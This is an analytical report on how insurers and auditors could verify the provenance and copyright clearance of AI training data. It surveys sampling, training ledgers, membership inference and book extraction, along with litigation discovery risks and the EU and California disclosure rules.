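Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 random documents from a corpus of one billion and finds that the developer had cleared all of them. If 0.1% of the corpus were uncleared, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the corpus, or one million documents, is uncleared. If each of those were a separately registered work, the minimum award of $750 per work would total $750 million, 15 times the highest limit now on sale for a separate AI policy.

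Larger samples help, but the cost rises in proportion to the sample size. The last column assumes $31 a document, roughly what the administrator of the Anthropic settlement expected to spend on each book.

| Documents checked, all clean | Highest likely number uncleared | At $750 each | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 million | $750 million | $93,000 |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | $75 million | $930,000 |
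| 300,000 | 10,000 | $7.5 million | $9.3 million |

In the earlier example, the fair premium for $50 million of cover was $2 million to $5 million, so the insurer could not afford the largest sample. The smallest sample might cost less than 5% of the premium but leaves far too much uncertainty.

These are upper limits, since few web pages have a registered copyright. A random sample can also miss the material that matters. The roughly 500,000 works in Anthropic's settlement would make up 0.05% of a corpus of one billion documents, and a sample of 3,000 documents would miss all of them about 22% of the time.

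An auditor can do much better by sampling the riskiest material separately. A random sample of 3,000 from the 2 billion documents behind the Google model described earlier would contain about six of its 4 million books. If the auditor instead drew all 3,000 from the books and found none uncleared, at most about 4,000 books would be uncleared, and the minimum award for them would be $3 million. Checking them would still cost about $93,000. The auditor would need a record that at least separates books from web pages.

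Sampling in this form suits a developer that says it has cleared all its training data. If a developer relies on fair use, the auditor will find unlicensed documents immediately, so it is more useful to estimate how many came from pirate libraries. In both cases the auditor can only sample the files that the developer supplies.

### Logs that the developer cannot quietly rewrite

A developer can keep a log during training to show that its list of training data is complete. The log usually relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing one letter in a file changes its hash, so a developer can publish the hash of a secret file today and prove later that the file has not changed.

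*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind. After each training step, or at chosen points, the developer records the documents used and a code for the model's current weights. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later one. An auditor recalculates the code for the whole dataset, then follows the chain from start to finish and confirms that its ends match the initial and final models. The auditor also looks for inconsistencies in the recorded results.

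Such a ledger would be very useful after a claim. If Anthropic had kept one since 2021, an insurer could have seen which books were used to train each model, a fact the court's order does not establish. But the developer writes the entries, so it could train on pirated novels, record the document numbers of Wikipedia articles, and still produce an unbroken chain.

### Re-running parts of the training

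An auditor can catch a false entry in a training record by repeating the step it describes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a four-part method, called proof-of-training-data, for doing this without repeating the whole run.

1. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
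2. A hash of the whole dataset determines the order in which the model sees the data. A cheat who changes one character of the declared dataset gets a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same model.
3. The auditor tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the text that the model has supposedly just seen. Models do unusually well on recent text and then partly forget it, so a checkpoint without this pattern is suspicious.
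4. The auditor repeats the training between suspicious checkpoints and compares the results.

The tests in the second and third parts used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. On a small model, they exposed invented checkpoints and runs from which the developer had secretly left out data. Secretly added data was harder to find, because an auditor cannot test for text that nobody has mentioned. Repeating the right segment of training did reveal it, but a modest amount hidden in a few segments could go undetected. Choi and colleagues said their method could not yet detect copyright violations. It also requires the developer to hand over its model and data, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that companies will resist this for commercial reasons.

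Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, remove much of this burden by having the checks run on the developer's own machines during training. Their software takes fingerprints of the data and the weights at every step, signs them, and adds them to a chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to confirm that the recorded data really produced the recorded change. Anyone can check the finished log cheaply and, if the developer is fully open, ask whether a particular text was or was not in the training data. The system made training a model with 2 billion parameters at most 19% slower. (Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers.)

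The random checks would usually find large additions and miss small ones. Suppose each step processes 2 million tokens, enough for about 15 novels. A developer that hid 5,000 pirated novels would need more than 330 steps, and the chance that the software repeated at least one of them would be about 96%. A developer that hid 150 novels in ten steps would be caught only about 10% of the time. This may be good enough for an insurer, since 150 novels would cost about $450,000 at the rate Anthropic paid, compared with about $15 million for 5,000.

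The faster version of the system depends on the developer being unable to forge or modify a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. The system could also cost a developer more than it saves on insurance. If a training run costs $100 million, making it 19% slower could add as much as $19 million to the cost, while records would earn a $3 million discount on a $50 million policy.

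### Proofs without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. An underwriter could ask for one when a client refuses to show its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer locks in its dataset and model, proves that training on that dataset produced the model, and then answers an auditor's questions. For example, an underwriter might ask how many books on a list of pirated titles are in the dataset.

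Proving a whole training run is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network much smaller than a modern language model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. The paper's own system is fast because it proves only how well a finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses, not how the model was trained. It took 131 seconds to prove the main calculations of a model with 13 billion parameters. An underwriter would learn almost nothing from this proof about where the training data came from.

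Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, is a better prospect for verification. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point because it often changes only a small added part of the model. Many small companies only fine-tune other firms' models. Even then, a proof would show which files the company used but not who owned them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims" about the data.

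### Testing the finished model

If the developer supplies nothing, an auditor can still test the model. A language model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to text it has seen in training, and membership inference tests look for this difference. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports results for one of the strongest tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test did better than chance, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always ranking a text from the training set above one that was not in it.

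The best measurement so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. Earlier studies often compared old texts with texts published after training ended, so a test could succeed by detecting newer topics. Banaei and colleagues avoided this by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents and randomly put one of each pair into the training data. They compared the new model with the original, which was trained on otherwise identical data.

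Reducing false alarms makes a test of this kind miss more documents. When Banaei and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of the documents the model wasn't trained on, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in its training data. Suppose an underwriter tests 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The researchers' test also relied on a near-identical comparison model, which no outside auditor would have. Simpler tests without one were barely better than guessing.

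Groups of documents were much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of showing that a model had trained on a collection, and 87 pairs were enough when the only comparison model was the checkpoint from before the final stage. This is promising for insurance, because an underwriter usually wants to know about a whole collection, such as LibGen, and could require the developer to supply an earlier checkpoint. But the documents in the experiment were chosen by coin flip, whereas the books in LibGen may differ from other books in ways that change the result. The test documents were mostly papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, and the signal weakened when training continued for a long time afterwards.

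The web contains so much repetition that it is unclear what "in the training set" means. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text the developer never used may overlap heavily with texts it did use. A model might recognise a famous novel from reviews and quotations alone.

### Planted markers and extracted books

Owners can make detection easier by planting a marker, such as a nonsense sentence, in their work before anyone copies it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) criticises ordinary membership tests because they offer no guarantee against false detection. A randomly chosen marker can provide that guarantee. If a publisher picks one of 1,000 equally plausible sentences at random and the model later rates that sentence the most likely of them, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 1,000.

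It is difficult to get a model to memorize a marker. Banaei and colleagues could detect most individual documents only after the model had been trained on them between four and eight times. Developers usually delete repeated documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did when two documents shared more than 90% of their short word sequences. A publisher would therefore have to put the same marker sentence in several different books. Markers also cannot help with books that developers copied before anyone added the markers.

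The strongest evidence that a model was trained on a book is a long passage from the book in the model's output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models that anyone can download, and found that the amount memorised varied greatly between books and between models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, despite filters meant to prevent this.

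An underwriter could run this test without the developer's help, and a positive result would also indicate a risk of claims over the model's output. A negative result would be weak evidence that the developer hadn't used the data, because models memorise only part of what they are trained on. An applicant that had trained on all of Books3 might pass a test of 200 books if its model had memorised none of them well.

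### Files that never reached a model

Even a perfect check of what a model was trained on would miss files that the developer copied but never used for training. Anthropic stated that none of its commercial models were trained on LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. If so, such a check would have found nothing from either library in those models, and the company would still have owed the $1.5 billion. An underwriter would need an inventory of every file on the developer's servers.

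Tests of the text a model produces also cannot tell one copy of a book from another. Anthropic's pirated and scanned copies of *The Lost Night* contained the same words, but the judge excused only the scan. Invoices, download logs and dated file records could show which copy the developer used, but an underwriter would have to rely on the developer to hand over all of them.

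## Would keeping records help or hurt a developer in court?

Invoices and download logs might satisfy an underwriter, but a developer may be reluctant to organize them because the people suing it could demand them too. In US civil cases, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A record that lists a pirate library helps authors prove that the developer copied their books and did so wilfully. Proof of wilfulness raises the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 a work. For a developer that used pirated copies, creating a new record of finished training often does more harm than good, but recording future training is usually worthwhile because the developer can still change what it copies.

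### What a developer gains by not knowing

Not knowing that a book was pirated gives a developer only limited protection, because infringement doesn't require knowledge. The developer would usually still owe at least $750 for the book. Section 401 of the copyright statute generally rules out the reduced $200 award for innocent infringers when the copied work carried a copyright notice, as most printed books do.

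Deliberate ignorance is risky too, because US courts may treat someone who strongly suspects a fact, and takes steps to avoid confirming it, as if they knew it. A developer that keeps no records mainly benefits by not creating easy proof of what its staff knew. For 5,000 pirated books, that proof could raise the theoretical maximum in statutory damages from $150 million to $750 million.

### Messages that took the place of records

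Plaintiffs have found such proof at companies that kept no provenance record for outsiders. In filings unsealed in January 2025, authors suing Meta quoted an engineer who felt uneasy about torrenting (downloading files shared by other users) from a company laptop. According to a memo, Meta approved the use of LibGen after staff raised it with "MZ", apparently its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta still won on fair use that June, but a claim that it had shared pirated files while downloading them remained. In the case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "legal/practice/business slog" that the company avoided by not buying the books.

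The New York Times and other news publishers have made similar use of internal messages against OpenAI and Microsoft. Their filing, which became public in September 2026, quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, as saying that the company's products are "largely substitutive" for publishers' work (Brittain, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Execs' Quotes Threaten AI Copyright Defense, News Outlets Argue*). Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that a Microsoft director called the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". These remarks are about harm to publishers, which matters for fair use, and would exist whether or not the companies recorded their sources.

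Other parts of the filing concern facts that a provenance record would contain. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) summarises allegations that a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", that Microsoft ran a secret web crawler for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's software removed copyright notices from more than 99% of the articles in the lawsuit. The last allegation would fall under "filtering" in a provenance record. It could be expensive, because US law sets separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of the rule against knowingly removing copyright information.

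The court has not ruled on any of this. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a fair use ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for statutory damages, each extra $100 in the average award would add about $1.1 billion, so evidence about what executives knew is worth a lot to both sides.

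These cases suggest that refusing to keep a formal record does not hide the facts from plaintiffs. Staff still discuss what they are downloading, and a joke or guess in a chat message can look worse than a dated entry in a table. But the evidence is one-sided, because these examples would not include a company whose employees wrote nothing down.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when a developer deletes a dataset without leaving a clear explanation. Judge Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) sets out most of the history.

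| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | An OpenAI employee downloads pirated books from LibGen. The company makes them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and later trains GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them |
| Mid-2022 | OpenAI deletes both datasets |
| March 2024 | Its lawyers tell authors suing the company that it deleted the datasets "due to their non-use" |
| January 2025 | An OpenAI lawyer testifies that legal counsel took part in the decision, and the company refuses to say more |
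| June 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the "non-use" explanation |
| November 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders it to hand over lawyers' messages about the deletion |
| February 2026 | Judge Stein sets that order aside |

The authors argue that OpenAI deleted the datasets to hide piracy. Their brief, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), alleges that staff called the datasets "LibGen1" and "LibGen2", and that OpenAI has never deleted any other training set. Wang read a sample of the lawyers' messages and thought they were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

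Stein ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of discovery, still protected the messages. A company gives up this privilege if it argues that it honestly believed its conduct was legal, because the other side is then entitled to see what its lawyers told it. OpenAI had only denied wilfulness, and it told the court it would not present a good-faith defence. Stein didn't decide whether OpenAI had acted wilfully. The company can still dispute this in other ways, but its employees can't testify that they thought the downloads were lawful.

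The privilege doesn't cover ordinary business discussion. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over emails and Slack messages about deleting the LibGen data and collecting more books, because most of this correspondence was not legal advice (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). In March 2026 she also ordered it to produce parts of Brockman's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

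Deleting the files did not remove the problem either, since OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) argues that developers can't win, because Alsup counted Anthropic's permanent library against it and Wang thought deletion could count against OpenAI. A company that isn't expecting a lawsuit can avoid this problem by deleting the files and keeping a dated list of what they were, with their hashes and the reason for deleting them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the files themselves.

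### What records can do for the defence

Records help most when a developer obtained its data lawfully. Contracts prove licences, and Anthropic's purchases of printed books helped it win on the scanned copies. Records can also limit the number of people with a claim, as in the earlier example, where a developer could show that only 5,000 of its million books were pirated. But an owner has to prove that the developer copied the work, and missing records can make that harder.

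A developer that says it can't search its data also takes a risk. In July 2026 the news publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding its ability to search its training data for their articles (*Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026)). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the motion as saying the truth came out only when a company witness testified for a second time. The motion was still pending in October. Under federal rules, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. An accurate index, kept from the start, would make it much harder to accuse a developer of hiding its search ability or destroying evidence.

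### Past training and future training

Suppose 5,000 of a developer's million books are pirated. If the developer checks its sources before training, it can leave those books out or buy copies at $20 each, for about $100,000 in total. The new record then contains nothing about piracy and proves any purchases.

If the same developer checks after training, it has already copied the books. At the rate Anthropic paid, it owes about $15 million whether it checks or not. Checking creates a document that plaintiffs can use and makes any further use of the files clearly knowing. It may still be worth checking if the developer would otherwise use the same files for its next model. But if the developer suspects its old data is pirated and has no plans to reuse it, the effect on damages favours not checking.

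The answer for future training is less clear if the developer relies on fair use. If the courts rejected that defence, a complete list of unlicensed works would identify the copyright owners who could sue. Having relied openly on a reasonable legal theory would give the developer some protection against a finding of wilfulness, but it might have to reveal its lawyers' advice to make that argument.

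### Investigators who were told not to write reports

Lawyers responding to cyberattacks have dealt with this conflict by avoiding written records. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, conducted between 2020 and 2022. About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told the firm investigating a breach not to write a final report. One investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

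Insurers contributed to this. Many cyber policies send a hacked company to a law firm from a list the insurer has approved, and lawyers who got much of their work this way were especially likely to forbid a report. Insurers therefore almost never received written findings that could have shown them which precautions worked. One underwriter had rewritten an insurer's approach to ransomware in 2020 from personal understanding, "not from real data". Insurers mostly accepted the arrangement because they would also have to pay if the findings helped someone sue their customer. A copyright insurer would have the same reason to prefer that developers not put their findings in writing.

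The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are. They also found a different pattern for security audits done before any attack, which are closer to a provenance audit. Lawyers sometimes toned these audits down, but most people interviewed thought companies did them anyway because better security outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer explained that an audit was unlikely to identify the very weakness that hackers later used. That doesn't apply to training data, because an audit that finds LibGen has found what authors would sue over.

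### Would an insurer's file be protected?

A provenance report written for an insurer would probably not be protected from disclosure to plaintiffs, because its purpose is to obtain insurance, not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a close precedent. After a 2015 data breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the judge ruled that they were part of normal business, even though lawyers had supervised them. In another case, a court protected a consultant's work for the restaurant chain Arby's because the company had hired the consultant only to help its lawyers judge whether it was following payment-card security rules.

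A developer could have its lawyers hire the auditor, as Arby's did, to make the audit privileged. But showing the results to an insurer could end that privilege, because disclosing privileged advice to an outsider usually does. Under the common interest doctrine, a policyholder can generally share documents about a claim with the liability insurer that is paying to defend it without losing privilege. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had squarely decided whether the doctrine covered cyber insurers. An applicant for AI cover would have a weaker argument, because there is no claim to defend yet and the insurer may still reject the application.

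Federal rules also require defendants to give plaintiffs any insurance policy that might cover the judgment. The application is often part of the policy, and plaintiffs can request other relevant documents. An insurer's promise of confidentiality doesn't override a court order. A judge can restrict who sees sensitive documents, but OpenAI and Microsoft messages that were initially redacted later became public.

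The safest approach is to keep facts and legal advice in separate documents. Privilege never protects facts, such as the date of a download, so a developer gives up little extra secrecy if an insurer asks only for a factual list. A fair use opinion letter, like those film insurers require, is riskier to share because it is legal advice.

### Possible remedies

Lawmakers could create a privilege for provenance audits. Schwarcz and colleagues propose one for investigations of cyberattacks, and a company would keep it even after sharing its findings with an insurer. But they would not extend it to audits done before an attack, because companies do those anyway and plaintiffs need the evidence. The second reason applies strongly to training data, where a broad privilege could hide the best proof of piracy from the writers whose work was copied. A narrower law could protect an auditor's opinions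 and leave invoices, logs and files open to discovery.

Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest a rule of evidence modelled on the one that stops a plaintiff from using a repair to prove that the owner was at fault before it. Under such a rule, a plaintiff could not use a developer's decision to remove pirated books as an admission about its earlier copying. This seems better than a broad privilege because it removes a penalty for improving and does not hide what happened.

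Another option is for an independent auditor to hold the findings and tell the insurer only whether the developer passed. Plaintiffs could still demand the auditor's files unless a law protected them. US law protects reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, but patients who sue can still obtain the original medical records. Trout and colleagues want a shared database of AI incidents and easier voluntary reporting for companies. Pooled reports would help insurers estimate how often datasets contain pirated work, but would not help them assess a particular applicant.

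The remaining remedy needs no new law. An insurer could cover only models trained after the developer starts keeping records, and exclude all earlier training. The developer would not have to investigate its past, so it would have less to fear from applying. But authors whose books it had already copied would get nothing from the policy, and the application form's general question about known problems would have to apply only to the new data.

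The new models would also need a new training set. If the developer reused its old library, the exclusion might remove most of the cover, and text written by an older model could bring some of the same uncertainty. The developer would have to act on what it found, since recording a book as pirated and using it anyway would be close to proof of wilfulness.

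## Do disclosure laws leave insurers anything to do?

Developers that sell in Europe or California now have to document their training data to some extent, but insurers still have plenty to ask about. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that launch general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. A California law has required something similar since January 2026. Neither law requires a list of individual works, and the EU regulator doesn't plan to check which works a developer used.

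### What the European template requires

The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and applies to open-source models too. It requires different levels of detail depending on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
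| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Which of its products the data came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
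| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

Small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any public text dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. At 130,000 tokens per book, Books3, the pirated collection of 196,640 books, would come to about 26 billion tokens, so the developer could leave it unnamed and mention books in a general description. Even the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement would come to only about 63 billion.

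The template is also vague about size. Developers choose from three ranges, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000.

The Commission kept the requirements light to protect trade secrets. It also reasoned that owners who have licensed their work already know about it. For websites missing from the published list, it only recommends that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular site.

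A company that adapts somebody else's model reports only the data it added and links to the original model's summary. If the original developer published no summary, the company has nothing to link to, and its report covers only the added data.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but the summary requirement went ahead on schedule. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not check the training data work by work.

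Developers have until August 2, 2027 to describe models they released before August 2025. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be too burdensome to find, provided they explain why. Such an explanation would be useful to an underwriter because the developer would be publicly admitting that it cannot reconstruct its own training data.

### What developers have published

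Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI in January 2026 and found none, though they found four from smaller developers and a similar but unlabelled file from Microsoft. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI, Google and Mistral instead published short descriptions in their models' technical documents.

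Enforcement seems to have changed this. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries by August 7. By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, though the lab believed another 46 models lacked a required summary. The lab grades summaries for transparency, meaning how clear and complete they are, and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights.

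| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI | Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers chose the scoring system themselves and counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteered more. The grades also measure only how well a developer filled in the form, because nobody outside the company can compare the answers with the data.

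AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so website owners couldn't check whether their pages were in it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security.

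### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, listed in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets and disclose whether the datasets include material protected by intellectual property rights. These two requirements make the summary closer to a clearance file than the European template is. Developers must also give the number of data points, the collection dates and the date of first use, though estimates are acceptable for datasets that keep changing.

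California's training data transparency law covers systems released since January 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

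Disclosures so far are broad. OpenAI's California summary covers all its systems together and dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. The court record in the authors' lawsuit shows that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018, which nobody could have learned from the summary.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

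In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force. Even a ruling for xAI would only suspend the law while the main case continued.

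### Bills that would go further

Some proposals come closer to what an insurer would need. California's AB 412 would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist. That is a fair point about web pages, but the Anthropic settlement showed that lawyers can match published books to their registrations. In the US Senate, the TRAIN Act, reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to find out whether it had copied their work. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on transparency about training data but did not oblige developers to disclose anything.

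### One summary against a film insurer's file

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2, 2026) is a good test because OpenAI wrote it after enforcement began. The table compares it with the documents film insurers expect from a producer.

| What a film insurer wants | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| A list of the works used | One named dataset, Common Crawl, without a version; the rest by type |
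| The owner of each work, and how they got the rights | Nothing; the template has no field for this |
| Licences | "Other", in place of yes or no, and a mention of "broad partnerships" |
| The source of each copy | Its own crawler, by name; types of website, without names; unnamed partners |
| Dates | Crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| A legal opinion on unlicensed works | No opinion; a statement that its crawler is designed to respect opt-outs and that it filters out some piracy sites |
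| Contributors' agreements | A mention of users and hired professionals, but no agreements |
| Past claims and refused permissions | Nothing; the template has no field for this |
| A lawyer's signed statement | None |

An underwriter reading OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra could not tell whether any particular novel, photograph or song was in the training data. The summary for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, describes the public datasets in nearly the same words, so comparing the two would not help anyone work out what had changed between the models. OpenAI also applies the GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases of that model, including any trained on data it had not collected when it wrote the summary.

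An underwriter would question the crawling dates, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015, more than two years after its crawling supposedly began. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else collected and passed on, but the template reserves this section for crawling by the developer or on its behalf. If another company collected the pages, an insurer would want to see the contract.

The filter for piracy sites also leaves a gap because it works on whole websites, using a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a guide. OpenAI includes document-sharing services among its most relevant sources, and users of such services can upload books they don't own.

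Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is even less informative about how the company got its books. It says that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, a practice Judge Alsup excused. But "acquired" could mean bought, borrowed or received, and the judge's ruling depended on how Anthropic got each copy. The template calls only for a description, so this answer may well satisfy the regulator.

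The template also requires the least detail about licences, which is where a film insurer requires the most. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that Bria, which trains only on licensed data, had relatively little to disclose. For licences, it only had to answer "yes" and tick the media they covered. That may satisfy the owners who signed the contracts, but an insurer worries about an owner who didn't sign one because someone else sold the licence without the right to do so.

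In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more broadly that disclosure laws leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind the choice of data. Those reasons also matter to an insurer, because damages and cover can both depend on whether a developer knowingly used a pirated book.

### Certificates and outside auditors

Some developers volunteer more than the law requires. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer Ed Newton-Rex set up in 2024, certifies companies that train only on material that they own or have licensed, or that is openly licensed or out of copyright. It does not certify companies that rely on fair use. It expects applicants to check their suppliers' rights to the data and to keep records of the data used to train each model.

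An insurer could accept a Fairly Trained certificate in place of some of its own questions, much as AIG once gave a discount to companies with a security certificate. But Fairly Trained's process depends largely on what applicants submit, so it is not a full audit. It also leaves out the large language-model developers that defend their training as fair use, whose data provenance is most in doubt.

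The White House has a broader arrangement with some of those companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, under a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Whether the auditors look at training data probably depends on those standards. Even if they do, an auditor worried about dangerous models might check the data for instructions on making weapons without asking who owned it.

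Even a thorough audit would help an insurer only if the developer let the insurer learn the results. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they are worried about trade secrets. The insurer doesn't need the results to be published, but it would need a copy of the report or an auditor who is allowed to discuss it.

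### Could insurers build on the law?

A public summary gives an underwriter a statement that is risky to falsify. The insurer could attach it to the application, so a developer that lied would risk losing its cover as well as being fined. For a small company, the fine is a bigger threat than losing the discount for keeping records. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, while the discount in the earlier example was $3 million on a $50 million policy. A one-in-five chance of the maximum fine would matter at least as much as the discount. However, the fine is for a poor summary, and a company can write a good one without keeping a record of each work.

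Insurers could check what the AI Office won't by sampling the riskiest part of the data and asking for invoices or licences. A developer that has listed its crawlers and datasets for the public summary the EU requires has already gathered some of the information for an insurer's form. Asking for the same facts would not give plaintiffs new evidence, since they can already read the summary.

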